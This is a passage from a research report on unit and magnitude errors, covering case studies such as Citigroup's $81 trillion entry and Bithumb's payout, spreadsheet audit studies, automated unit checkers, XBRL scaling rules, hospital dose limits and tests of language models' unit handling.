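The corrected comparison still contained an error. The first notice repeated the estimate of 34,700, as did Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* when explaining the miscalculation. The researchers had taken the method from a 2018 study of cooking with hot oil and applied it to the levels in their own samples. In a second notice in September 2025, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) said that they had misinterpreted the formula and that the estimate should be 7,900,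 about 2% of the reference dose. Together, the two errors had made the exposure look 44 times larger, relative to the dose, than it was.

Any reader of the article could have caught the first error by redoing the multiplication. Finding the second required knowledge of the 2018 experiment and of which utensils belonged in the formula. The second error was also smaller, a factor of 4.4, and the result looked just as plausible.

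The authors again maintained that their core findings stood. They had set out to learn whether the products contained flame retardants, not whether the exposure was unacceptable, and they noted that a reference dose does not mark the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable exposure. This fairly defends the laboratory measurements, which neither error affected. It doesn't defend the comparison with the reference dose, which they had used to indicate how much the contamination might matter and which now suggests the opposite.

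### Two payments

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, as Gandel and Franklin (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* article *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*. A check for possible sanctions violations had stopped four payments, worth $280 in total, to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not.

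A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, approved it for processing the next morning. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. No money left Citigroup, and the bank said its controls would also have stopped any from leaving.

The wrong number passed through only two handoffs, from the screen to the reviewer and from the reviewer to the ledger. Almost any upper limit on the field would have stopped it. Even a limit of $1 trillion, far too loose for everyday use, would have blocked the $81 trillion entry. The human reviewer had the amount available before the payment went through but missed that it was about 290 billion times too large. Reconciliation caught the error only after the payment.

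An employee of Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, entered bitcoin instead of won while handling rewards for a promotion, and 249 users received about 620,000 bitcoins (The Korea Times, 2026). The error occurred at about 19:00 on 6 February 2026, according to the country's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, in *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026). The exchange had meant to give away 620,000 won, or $426, according to *South Korea Crypto Exchange Bithumb Says System Flaws Led to $40 Billion* (Kim, 2026).

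The payout had the right number, 620,000, but the wrong unit, bitcoin instead of won. Comparing the number with the plan for the promotion would not have caught the error, and neither would a range check on the number alone. fnnews (2026) valued the bitcoins at about 60 trillion won, which makes the payout roughly 97 million times too large.

Bithumb held only about 42,000 bitcoins, so it had credited its users with about 15 times as many as it owned. Its policy was to compare each transfer with its holdings. The chief executive, Lee Jae-won, told a parliamentary committee that this check had failed, and pointed to a lag of about 24 hours in updating balances. The lag explains the late discovery better than it explains the approval, because even a day-old balance should have been far below the 620,000 bitcoins credited. Lee also said that a requirement for several people to approve a payment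 was lost during a system upgrade, fnnews reported.

Users sold 1,786 of the bitcoins within minutes, before Bithumb froze their accounts, and the price of bitcoin fell by 17%. The exchange recovered most of the coins. It has since paid about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation, according to The Korea Times.

Other exchanges had similar weaknesses. Inspectors found that three of the five largest compared their ledgers with their actual coin holdings only once every 24 hours (Financial Services Commission, *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges*, 2026). Four did not automatically check payouts against the payout plan, and four let a single person approve a payout (채, *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*, 2026).

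In April 2026 the regulator announced that exchanges would have to compare ledgers with holdings every five minutes and automatically block any payout whose unit or quantity differs from the plan. The payout check addresses Bithumb's error more directly because it checks the unit and blocks a wrong payment before anyone receives it. Reconciling ledgers with holdings only detects an error after it has happened, as 채 points out. That was soon enough at Citigroup, where the money was still inside the bank after 90 minutes, but Bithumb's users could sell at once, so even a five-minute cycle might have been too slow to prevent every sale.

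### What case reports leave out

Detailed inquiries are good evidence of how an error spreads and why people overlook it. The Mars navigators and the technician in Montreal both sensed that a number was off. The navigators sent e-mails and the technician started a sum without finishing it, but neither action stopped the process. Estimates of detection probability would not have predicted this, because they count a flagged value as caught. The inquiries also show that a second reviewer may add little. Captain Pearson and the Citigroup official both approved a wrong figure that someone else had prepared.

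Such cases are much less useful for learning how common the errors are. Most became public because of a loss, an accident or a published mistake, as JPMorgan's faulty risk spreadsheet did. NASA's board said that mistakes occur on spacecraft projects and that existing processes usually catch them in time. Mistakes caught in time seldom lead to an inquiry. Even Captain Weir's correct calculation is on record only because the same aircraft ran out of fuel later that day.

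Banking also lacks comprehensive public data on near misses, in which a bank processes a wrong amount but is able to recover the money, because banks do not have to report them to regulators. Experts told Fortune (2025) that errors as large as Citigroup's are extremely rare, but an internal report seen by Gandel and Franklin listed 10 near misses of $1 billion or more at Citigroup in 2024 and 13 the year before. These counts leave out errors that staff corrected before processing, and they cannot be converted to an error rate without the number of payments the bank handled.

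The cases are even weaker evidence of how well a check works. A limit that would have stopped $81 trillion or a fuel density of 1.77 is easy to name in hindsight. The reports don't show how many correct values the same limits would have flagged over years of ordinary use, or how soon staff would have begun to dismiss the warnings. To measure that, an auditor has to examine both correct and wrong results in a sample chosen without regard to the outcome.

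## Audits and experiments on spreadsheet errors

Spreadsheet researchers have come closest to taking such a sample. They have counted the errors in working spreadsheets and planted errors in others to see who finds them. Spreadsheets are also a close precedent for agent pipelines. A formula such as =B4*C4 multiplies whatever numbers are in those two cells, and any recorded units are in a header that the formula does not use. Its result then feeds further formulas, often on other sheets, so a long calculation passes along many numbers without their units.

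*Ensuring Spreadsheet Integrity with Model Master* (Paine, 2008) points out that spreadsheets have little redundancy. A mistyped cell reference still points to some cell, so the formula still gives a number. Paine retells an Oxford story about John Keble, who kept the books of Oriel College and could not explain a deficiency of between £1,800 and £1,900. He had added the date to the college's liabilities. A spreadsheet would also add a year to a sum of money without flagging an error.

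### How many spreadsheets contain errors

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, lists 85 working spreadsheets that auditors, most from commercial firms, inspected for several days each. The auditors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. Panko also reports an average error rate of 3.9% of cells across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. Programmers make errors at a similar rate, with faults in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines in four large collections of code inspections.

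Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Spreadsheet quality assurance*, reviewed 122 papers and quoted the 94% figure from two articles published in 2007 and 2009. In 2024, the technology site Slashdot presented it as a new finding under the headline *Study Finds 94% of Business Spreadsheets Have Critical Errors*, changing "faults" to "critical errors".

Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, examined the seven sources behind an earlier version of Panko's figures, which put the error rate at 5.2% of cells. Three of the seven were unpublished, and most included little or no explanation of what counted as an error. The 5.2% rate came from only 43 spreadsheets, 30 of which were project-finance models from a single source. That source's 6.9% rate was the share of formulas about which reviewers raised "issues" in the first version of each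 model, and the developers then revised each model six times on average. The average error rate for the other 13 spreadsheets is 1.3%.

In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), the same three researchers, Powell, Lawson and Baker, examined 25 spreadsheets from five organisations. They had two people audit each spreadsheet independently, then asked its developer about every issue the auditors had flagged. Of the 381 issues, 117 (31%) turned out to be errors. Sixteen of the spreadsheets contained an error, and 11 contained one that changed a number.

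Comparing audits shows how much the answer depends on the definition.

| Spreadsheets audited | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| 273 from UK small-business tax returns | errors that meant more tax was due | 10.7% |
| 20 from 10 companies | errors one auditor found in about two hours | 25% |
| 25 from five organisations | confirmed errors that changed a number | 44% |
| The same 25 | all errors the developer confirmed | 64% |
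| 22 audited by KPMG | "major" errors | 91% |
| 30 project-finance models | issues raised on the first version | 100% |

The KPMG row doesn't fit the pattern, since a stricter definition should give a lower share. The choice of spreadsheets may explain it. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) warns that samples can be biased towards spreadsheets that somebody already suspected or, in the other direction, towards important ones that had already had more scrutiny. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that Panko interviewed two professional auditors, whose figures both suggested that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one called "show stopper" errors.

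The time spent on an audit also affects how many errors it finds. Panko's intensive audits took about a person-week per spreadsheet. Powell and his co-authors had earlier audited 50 spreadsheets in an average of 3.25 hours each and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) suggests that these shorter audits may have missed some errors, and notes that the inspectors simply received the files. An error rate of 1% to 2% of formula cells is a reasonable working figure for finished spreadsheets, but Powell and his co-authors consider the published evidence too weak for a reliable estimate.

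### From wrong cells to wrong results

If a share p of formulas is wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that n formulas are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1% wrong, a result that depends on 100 cells has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being right. At Panko's laboratory rate of 3.9%, the chance is about 2%. For a 95% chance, no more than about one cell in 2,000 could be wrong. Paine gives a range of 0.3% to 3% for the error rate and concludes that 100 cells have about a 30% chance of containing an error. That is roughly correct for the bottom of the range, but at the top the chance is 95%.

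The calculation is too pessimistic in two ways. People usually write a formula once and copy it, so wrong cells come in batches. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that in the audit of 50 spreadsheets, each error covered an average of 10.05 cells. Many errors also don't affect any result. This was true of 47 of the 117 errors in the audit of 25 spreadsheets, often because a formula pointed to a wrong cell that held the same value as the right one.

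| Assumptions for a result that depends on 100 cells | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| 1% of cells wrong, all independent, every error matters | 37% |
| The same, but 40% of errors have no effect | 55% |
| Ten formulas, each copied ten times, 1% of formulas wrong, every error matters | 90% |

Errors also cluster in a few spreadsheets. Two of the 25 files contained 66 of the 117 errors, while all five files from one small consulting company had none. An average error rate is therefore too high for a careful organisation and much too low for a careless one.

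Most errors that changed a result changed it only slightly. Powell and colleagues could express 66 effects as percentages, and 47 were below 10%. Four were above 100%, and the largest monetary error was about $110 million. The researchers measured each change against the uncorrected value, so correcting a result that was ten times too small would have appeared as a 900% change, but the largest change was 416.5%. Correcting a result that was ten times too large would have appeared as a 90% change, and just four of the 25 spreadsheets had any change that big.

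Tenfold errors seem to be rare in finished spreadsheets. As Powell and colleagues also suggest, developers may look for errors in the results that matter and correct them, so the remaining errors are small or in places nobody looks. But the audit did not test the input data, because most of it was undocumented and there was no practical way to check it. If somebody had entered a column of figures in thousands of dollars as if they were in dollars, the audit would still have passed every formula.

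The article about this audit at one point gives the total as 177 errors instead of 117. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) repeats the 177, along with 79 errors that had an effect instead of 70. Subtracting the 47 harmless errors from the total reveals the mistake, because 177 minus 47 is 130, not 70.

### What inspectors find and miss

In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people found 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet on average, according to Panko. People found harder errors much less often. One experiment gave experienced developers a spreadsheet with 14 planted errors. Each of the seven hardest errors was found by fewer than 40% of the participants, and each of the three hardest by fewer than 10%. More than 40% missed even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14.

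Groups find more errors than individuals do. In an experiment of Panko's, individuals found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%. If three people each missed 37% of errors independently, together they would miss only 0.37³, or 5%. The teams missed 17%, so inspectors tend to overlook the same errors. Even so, Panko reports that teams were much better than individuals at finding the hardest ones.

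Omissions are particularly hard to find because nothing on the sheet is visibly wrong. Other aids have had mixed results. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who had read a list of error types found more examples of poor practice but fewer wrong numbers. In another, people who could see the formulas found no more errors than people who saw only the values. In one test that Panko cites, auditing software caught only 27% of the planted errors.

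In one experiment that comes close to testing a sanity check, students building a spreadsheet received a list of advice on layout, simple formulas or testing, or no list at all. The testing list included advice to decide whether the numbers looked reasonable and to verify calculations with a calculator. Students without a list made 6.4 errors on average, while the three groups with lists averaged between 4.2 and 4.6. The other two lists worked about as well as the one on testing, so the benefit may have come from taking more care in general.

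Panko says that every study of overconfidence in spreadsheet work has found it. In one unpublished study, developers could not see how their spreadsheets could contain an error after they had spent "so much time" testing them. When asked whether they had spent 20% to 40% of their working time on testing, roughly what Panko recommends, they typically replied that this would be crazy. Panko attributes the overconfidence to people remembering the errors they fix and having no way to count the ones they miss. This explanation is persuasive, but overconfidence does not account for every faulty spreadsheet. Some developers in the audit of 25 already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" and had decided that the answer was close enough.

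### Unit slips in the error counts

None of these audits reports a rate for unit or magnitude errors. Researchers have mostly classified errors by how they arise. A common scheme divides them into mechanical errors (such as typing mistakes), logic errors and omissions. Powell and colleagues used six types, including wrong references and wrong input data. A magnitude error could belong to almost any of these types. It would be an input error if someone typed the figure in the wrong unit, an omission if a formula lacked a conversion, and a logic error if the formula divided where it should have multiplied.

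Some of the errors classified in other categories were clearly large. In a widely used exercise, participants calculate the price of a wall built by two people working three eight-hour days. In one experiment that Panko describes, 53% of all errors were omissions, and in almost all of these the participant left out the number of workers, days or hours. Leaving one out makes the labour cost too low by a factor of two, three or eight, respectively. A unit check would not detect a missing number of workers, because a head count has no dimension. Researchers have written programs that infer units from a spreadsheet's labels, but the audits do not report how many errors such programs would have caught.

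### A factor of two at JPMorgan

In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on its London traders' credit derivative positions, which were so large that others in the market nicknamed one trader the London Whale. That January the bank adopted a new model of the portfolio's value at risk, an estimate of the most it could lose in a day under all but the worst conditions. The bank's own inquiry, *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), found that staff ran the model in a series of spreadsheets and copied data from one to the next by hand.

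One step calculated how much a rate had changed relative to its level. The modeller meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide the difference by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out at half its proper size. If a rate rose from 100 to 104, the spreadsheet gave 4/204, or 2.0%, instead of 4/102, or 3.9%. Halving every change halves the volatility, which measures how widely the changes spread, and lower volatility means a lower value at risk.

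The task force concluded that the error probably had this effect on volatility, but could not determine how much it had lowered the final figure. The bank first reported an average value at risk of $67 million for the portfolio's division in the first quarter, then went back to the old model and reported $129 million. The error may account for only part of the gap, because the two models also differed in other ways. The error did not cause the losses, which came from the positions, but it made those positions look safer.

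A dimensional check would have passed the formula, because the sum and the average of two rates have the same unit. A range check on the result would have been unlikely to catch the error. By the earlier formula, it catches a factor-of-two error half the time if the spread of correct values is 0.1 decades, and only about 7% of the time if the spread is 0.2 decades. The new result was far below the reference value from the old model, but people in the division already thought the old model was too conservative, so they expected a lower number. Working out one row by hand would have exposed the error without anyone having to judge what was plausible.

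### Language models as spreadsheet auditors

In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, Thorne (2025) gave 20 language models a small profit-and-loss spreadsheet with 12 planted errors and let each model answer once. The best found all 12, the worst found two, and the average was eight (67%). The human average is 60%, although on different spreadsheets. The models did well on wrong formulas but often missed errors that a person might spot first, such as a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. Thorne suggests that they need an explicit instruction to look for outlying values.

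The same models also calculated a bid for the wall. Sixteen of the bids were correct, and the wrong ones in Thorne's results were between 19% and 46% too high. Errors of that size would not look strange to a client, and no ordinary range check would catch them.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) is a harder test, and it counts unit errors separately. Financial experts planted errors of ten types in 100 large business workbooks, which averaged 21 sheets each, and did not tell the models where or what the errors were. Eight models worked as agents, with tools for reading and changing the files. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected 50% of the cells that needed changing but produced a completely correct workbook in only 12% of cases. A single wrong cell fails the task, even if it is one the agent should have left alone.

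Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 45% of the cells affected by unit mismatches, and the other seven models corrected between 10% and 33%. Unit mismatches were of middling difficulty for Claude, ranking fifth of ten error types. Wrong averages, the category closest to JPMorgan's mistake, were harder, and no model corrected more than 38% of those cells. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do. The scores also don't measure how common each type of error is, because the experts chose which errors to plant.

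The agent failed mainly because it had not inspected enough of the workbook or had changed the wrong cells. In one task that involved building part of a banking model, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote standard textbook formulas that referred to the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the cells were correct. This is another example of Paine's problem, because a formula that refers to the wrong row still returns a number.

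### From formulas to agents

The compounding formula applies to any chain of steps, including an agent's, but spreadsheet audits don't give an agent's error rate per step, because people typing formulas and models choosing tool calls make different mistakes. The assumption that errors are independent also needs rechecking, because an agent that misreads a unit early on may repeat the mistake in every later step that uses the same passage.

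The larger difference is that a spreadsheet formula stays the same until somebody changes the cell. An auditor can inspect the same formula that produced an earlier result, and a correction lasts. An agent may use a different source, tool or order of steps the next time it does the same task. Each log covers only one run, so an auditor has to sample many. If a unit slip occurs in 1% of runs, a sample of 20 logs has an 18% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires about 300 logs. The auditor must still recognise the slip. If an agent saves its calculation as a script or spreadsheet and reuses it, an auditor can check that part once, as with any other formula.

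If an agent makes an error only occasionally, the affected figure jumps, and comparing it with the previous run's result can expose the error. The same comparison works poorly for a wrong spreadsheet formula, because the formula repeats its error every month and last month's total is wrong too.

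## Automatic checks on program code, company filings and drug doses

Software can find some of the unit errors in agent logs, which reduces how much people have to read. Programmers, financial regulators and hospitals have run external validators on quantities for years, and have recorded what the validators missed and how people responded to the warnings.

### Units in program code

Most programming languages store a length and a time as the same kind of number, so a program can add one to the other. Microsoft's F# language lets programmers attach units to numbers. Andrew Kennedy, who worked out the theory behind this feature, explains it in *Units of Measure in F#*. The programmer declares units such as m and s, then writes them in angle brackets after constants, such as 3.5<m> for a height and 9.8<m/s^2> for gravity. An object dropped from height h lands at a speed of √(2gh). Multiplying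 g by h gives m²/s², and the square root of that is m/s, so the compiler infers that the speed is in m/s. If the programmer adds the height to the acceleration, the compiler rejects the line and reports that the units differ.

An F# programmer converts centimetres to inches by dividing by 2.54<cm/inch>. The compiler checks the unit of this factor but not its value. If the programmer types 25.4, the units are still correct, but every converted length is a tenth of what it should be.

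The compiler also erases all units before the program runs, according to the *Units of Measure* chapter of the F# specification. A number that arrives from a file or tool call therefore has whatever unit the code assigns to it. Kennedy thinks unit labels and a checker would in all likelihood have prevented the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. The checker would have had to cover the program that wrote the impulse file, because the navigation software already used the correct unit.

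Old code is harder to check because it has no unit labels. Orchard, Contrastin and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* that scientific Fortran programs declare about one variable for every ten lines, so a million-line weather model would need about 100,000 labels. Their checker, CamFort, requires only some of them. Programmers write the labels in comments, which other software ignores, so they can label a large program a little at a time.

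*Incremental units-of-measure verification* (Danish, Orchard and Rice, 2024) demonstrates CamFort on the equation for a moving object, x = ½at² + v₀t + x₀. The tool suggests labelling three of the five variables, and the programmer enters m/s² for a, m/s for v₀ and metres for x. CamFort then turns every addition and assignment into an equation between units. The terms of a sum must have the same unit, so v₀t and x₀ must both be in metres, and t must therefore be in seconds. If the equations have no solution, CamFort reports an inconsistency. In a collection of small programs, this kind of inference cut the number of labels needed by about 80%. At that rate, the million-line model would still need 20,000 labels.

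Danish and his co-authors tried CamFort on parts of a widely used American weather model. They wrote 71 labels for about 900 lines of code, using the programmers' comments and, where those were not enough, textbooks. In one equation they found a conversion from grams to micrograms that multiplied by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, which makes the result a trillion times too small. They also found a contradiction in the units of some wind-speed variables. A third warning was harmless because the code mixed temperature changes in kelvins and degrees Celsius, and a change of one kelvin equals a change of one degree Celsius.

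### Checkers that guess the labels

Some checkers need no labels from the programmer. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents one for drone flight software. Earlier research had attributed more than 10% of the bugs in such software to unit errors, broadly defined to include measuring from the wrong starting point. More than 30% of those bugs caused crashes. Mistakes are easy to make because the messages between drones and their control computers give distances in metres in more than 450 fields and in centimetres in another 35.

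SA4U takes some units from the files that define these messages. It finds others by running the drone's software in a simulator and comparing each variable with quantities whose units are already known. A variable that always matches the simulated altitude in metres is probably in metres, and one that is always 100 times larger is probably in centimetres.

SA4U distinguishes metres from centimetres, which a purely dimensional check does not. In one known bug, the drone program ArduPilot predicted a drone's distance from an obstacle by subtracting metres from centimetres. Suppose the obstacle is 30 m away and the gap closes by 5 m every second. After four seconds the gap is 10 m, but the faulty line subtracts 20 from 3,000, divides by 100 and returns 29.8 m.

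SA4U found 14 unreported bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, a similar program. It also found five of six known bugs. An older checker that tracks only dimensions found none of the 14. However, only two of the 14 were mix-ups between units of the same dimension. In one of these, a satellite-navigation driver failed to convert milliseconds to microseconds. Most of the others involved reference frames, such as an angle measured from the front of a sensor when the program expected it to be measured from the front of the drone.

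Guessing the labels can cause false alarms. Taylor and colleagues examined SA4U's output for five randomly chosen files and judged 12 of the 32 reports (38%) to be wrong. Some came from incorrect guesses, such as labelling an altitude in metres as centimetres. Nobody knows how many unit errors the two programs contain, so the share that SA4U missed is unknown.

Spreadsheets usually do have labels, in the headers. Chambers and Erwig (2009), in *Automatic detection of dimension errors in spreadsheets*, wrote an Excel add-in that reads the headers and works out the dimension of each formula. Their example calculates a phone bill:

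base fee + max(hours × 60 − free minutes, 0) × charge

The header "charge" could mean money or electricity, and the add-in works out which from the formula. Free minutes can be subtracted only from minutes, so the 60 must be in minutes per hour. The base fee is in dollars, so the last product must be in dollars too, and the charge must be in dollars per minute.

The collection had 1,977 spreadsheets with formulas, but the add-in recognised dimensions in only 487. More than 700 of the rest were grade sheets, which have no units. In a random sample of 40 spreadsheets, the add-in flagged 21 errors, three of them false alarms. Copied formulas spread the 18 real errors over 105 cells. Fifteen of the 18 errors broke the rule for addition, for instance by adding dollars to hours.

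These figures overstate the add-in's performance, because it misread the headers in 10 of the 40 spreadsheets and the researchers corrected them by hand before running the check. The researchers also caution that an inconsistency doesn't prove the result is wrong, since the mistake may be in the header. The check also misses some errors. It would accept a formula that multiplies one car's fuel by another car's miles per gallon, because the answer is still in miles.

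### Scaling errors in company filings

Since 2009, US rules have also required companies to publish their accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with a machine-readable tag giving its meaning and unit. In the current version, people and software read the same document. If the invented company's report shows revenue of 48,200 under the header "in thousands of dollars", software uses a hidden scale value of 3 to multiply the figure by 10³. If the preparer forgets the scale, the page looks the same but software reads the revenue as $48,200.

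The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has been warning companies about such errors since 2019. Its first notice, *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019), concerned public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors. One company had reported $800 million in the readable document and $8 billion in the data. *Scaling Errors Between Entity Common Stock Shares Outstanding and Common Stock Shares* (2020) described filings that gave two share counts more than a hundredfold apart, some because of three extra zeros. *Sample Letter to Companies Regarding Their XBRL Disclosures* (2023) included a paragraph on the same problem. The errors have continued, and in July 2025 XBRL US (2025), the industry body for the format, published another warning from SEC staff, in which one company's $78 million had become $78.

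The best recent measurement of scale errors in company filings is *The float you can't check*, by the data vendor Ideagen, which covers 5,272 companies that reported a public float for 2024. Of these companies, 1.6% had an error of scale or decimal point in their latest float, and 2.7% had one in at least one of two years. All 83 errors in the latest floats were shifts of roughly a thousandfold or more. Ideagen calls 2.7% a minimum, because a float that was 20% too high would have looked normal. An older estimate, in *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors*, is that 8% to 12% of filings had scale errors. The difference between the two rates isn't evidence of a decline, because a filing contains many figures besides the public float that could be wrong.

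A committee at XBRL US publishes rules that companies can run before they file. One of them, *Scaling Error in EntityPublicFloat* (2025), flags a small business whose public float is below $1,000 or above $250 million, and any other company whose float is below $1 million or above $10 trillion. *DQC 0095* compares the two share counts. *Balance Sheet Numerical Scaling* (2024) checks whether an entire filing is in the wrong scale, and *Invalid Value for Percentage Items* (2020) checks for percentages entered as whole numbers. Each rule misses some errors because of its limits.

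| Figure tested | What the rule flags | An error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Public float of a small business | under $1,000 or over $250 million | $20 million entered as 20,000 |
| Public float of other companies | under $1 million or over $10 trillion | $5 billion entered as 5,000,000 |
| Two share counts | one over 100 times the other | one count ten times too large |
| Balance sheet of a larger company | no value above 1,000,000 | assets of $2 billion entered as 2,000,000 |
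| Percentages | values above 10, meaning 1,000% | 5% entered as 5 |

The float rule would have caught the $78. Its basic limits would have allowed the $8 billion, but a later addition flags floats above $2.5 billion when the company's revenue suggests a much smaller firm.

There is limited evidence that such rules improve the data. XBRL US's *SEC Filers Decreased Errors by 64 Percent by Using Data Quality Committee* (2016) compares the first quarters of 2015 and 2016 without a control group, and covers only errors addressed by the first set of rules. Those rules dealt with wrong signs, dates and relationships between values, not scaling. Foshag (2025) found no evidence that share prices reflected information less efficiently when a filing broke the committee's rules, and attributes this mainly to a weak link between broken rules and seriously less precise accounting figures. The number of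 flags is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

AI applications can already query XBRL filings through the Model Context Protocol, according to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026). *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo, 2026) describes a test on 5,000 annual reports in which the AI's error rate was 18.2% with plain text and 9.2% with XBRL. About half of the errors the researchers identified were scaling errors, according to XBRL US's summary (2025), and XBRL almost eliminated them because it gives amounts in full dollars.

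The same feature makes a company's own error harder to notice. An agent that reads "$78 million" in the document gets the right figure, but one that queries the data gets 78 with the unit "US dollars" and no indication of an error. SEC staff tell companies to compare the two versions before filing, and an agent can make the same comparison after retrieving them.

### Dose limits in hospitals

In medicine, a magnitude error can reach a patient within minutes. *Tenfold medication dose prescribing errors* (Lesar, 2002) counted 200 tenfold errors in 18 months at one teaching hospital. A misplaced decimal point accounted for 87, an extra zero for 63 and a missing zero for 50. The dose was too small in 39% of cases, and an upper limit alone would not catch those. *Tenfold Medication Errors* (Doherty and McDonnell, 2012) found 252 in five years of reports at a children's hospital, about 4% of its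 medication reports. Twenty-two of the 252 described harm to a patient. Both studies count only errors that somebody noticed, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Prescribing systems compare a dose with a table of limits, which for children usually depend on body weight. Suppose the limit for a drug is 15 mg per kilogram. A child of 20 kg can have up to 300 mg, so the system flags an order for 3,000 mg. But if a nurse weighs the child in pounds and enters 44 as kilograms, the limit rises to 660 mg. A doctor who calculates the dose from the same record will order 2.2 times the intended dose, and the check will pass it because the dose and the limit contain the same error.

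Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, have a similar table called a drug library. When a nurse enters a rate beyond a soft limit, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can dismiss. If the rate is beyond a hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse changes it.

Staff in many hospitals dismiss most drug safety alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians had overridden between 49% and 96% of alerts. These included alerts about allergies and drug interactions as well as doses, and many of the overrides were medically justified. *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety in critically ill patients* (Rothschild et al., 2005) found that switching on pump limits did not measurably reduce serious medication errors, partly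 because nurses often overrode the warnings or bypassed the drug library.

A nurse cannot dismiss a hard limit, so its override rate is always zero. On many pumps, however, the nurse can enter the infusion rate without choosing a drug from the library. Neither hard nor soft limits then apply, and a count of overrides does not include these cases.

Blocking changes behaviour more than warning does, but it can stop treatment that a patient needs. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an almost unavoidable block on orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians who met the block gave up the order 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed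 treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. A hard dose limit carries the same risk when an unusual dose is the right one. A validator that withholds values from an agent therefore needs a quick way to release a correct one.

### Labels, upkeep and ignored warnings

The checks on code, filings and doses all depend on labels, and people dislike writing them. Rice and Orchard, two of CamFort's developers, report that many users find it onerous to add units to existing code, even to part of it. The two developers have turned to machine learning to infer units from variable names and comments. SA4U's false alarms suggest that such guesses need checking too. It takes less work to record the unit when a value first enters the system, which for an agent is in the tool's output.

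Limits also need continual upkeep. According to an XBRL US presentation, exceptions usually take up 70% of a rule. The public-float rule, for example, has an exception for companies with revenue under $100 million and a float between $250 million and $700 million, because a small firm can have a high market value. By June 2026 the XBRL US rule set had reached version 30. Fixed dollar limits also go out of date as prices rise. Hospitals likewise have to update their limits whenever they add a drug or a ward to a pump's library.

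False alarms do the most damage where people have the least time to investigate. A programmer can look through 32 reports in an afternoon and discard 12, but a nurse starting an infusion has to decide at once. When errors are rare, most of the values a check flags can easily be correct, as calculated earlier, and staff who see mostly false alarms learn to dismiss every warning. Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. A company that trusts a wrong flag may try to change a figure that was right, so XBRL US tests every new rule on past filings.

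## Tests of how language models handle numbers and units

When nobody has recorded a unit or set a limit, an agent depends on the model's own handling of the numbers. The model has to read, convert and calculate quantities correctly, and it has to notice when a quantity it receives is wrong. Most tests measure only one of these abilities.

### Converting units

For *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) generated 3,600 short word problems with exact answers. A program then rewrote the numbers in many of them without changing the quantities, such as 25% to 0.25, 8230 to 8.23 × 10³ and 2 m to 200 cm. It made five kinds of rewrite, with 1,000 problems for each. Five systems answered the problems, all built on models that anyone can download, with one model included at two levels of compression.

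When the rewrite changed the units, four systems got between 97.1% and 99.9% of the answers right, and Mistral Small 4 got 69.9%. Mistral had solved 98.0% of the same problems in their original units, so arithmetic was not the difficulty. Of its 301 errors, 265 were wrong by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. In one problem, the model had to give the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. It correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres, then answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3 metres.

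A purely dimensional check would accept that answer, but a unit check that carried the centimetres along from the question would catch the slip.

The errors depended heavily on the kind of problem. Mistral got 98% right when combining volumes, 61% when taking a fraction of a capacity, and 44% when multiplying a length. Its median answer to these problems was 11 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room to write out a conversion. The median was 53 tokens for GPT-OSS-20B and at least 168 for the three Qwen systems. Atta-Duncan had switched off the reasoning modes of Mistral and Qwen, and did not test whether Mistral would have done better if it had written out more of its working.

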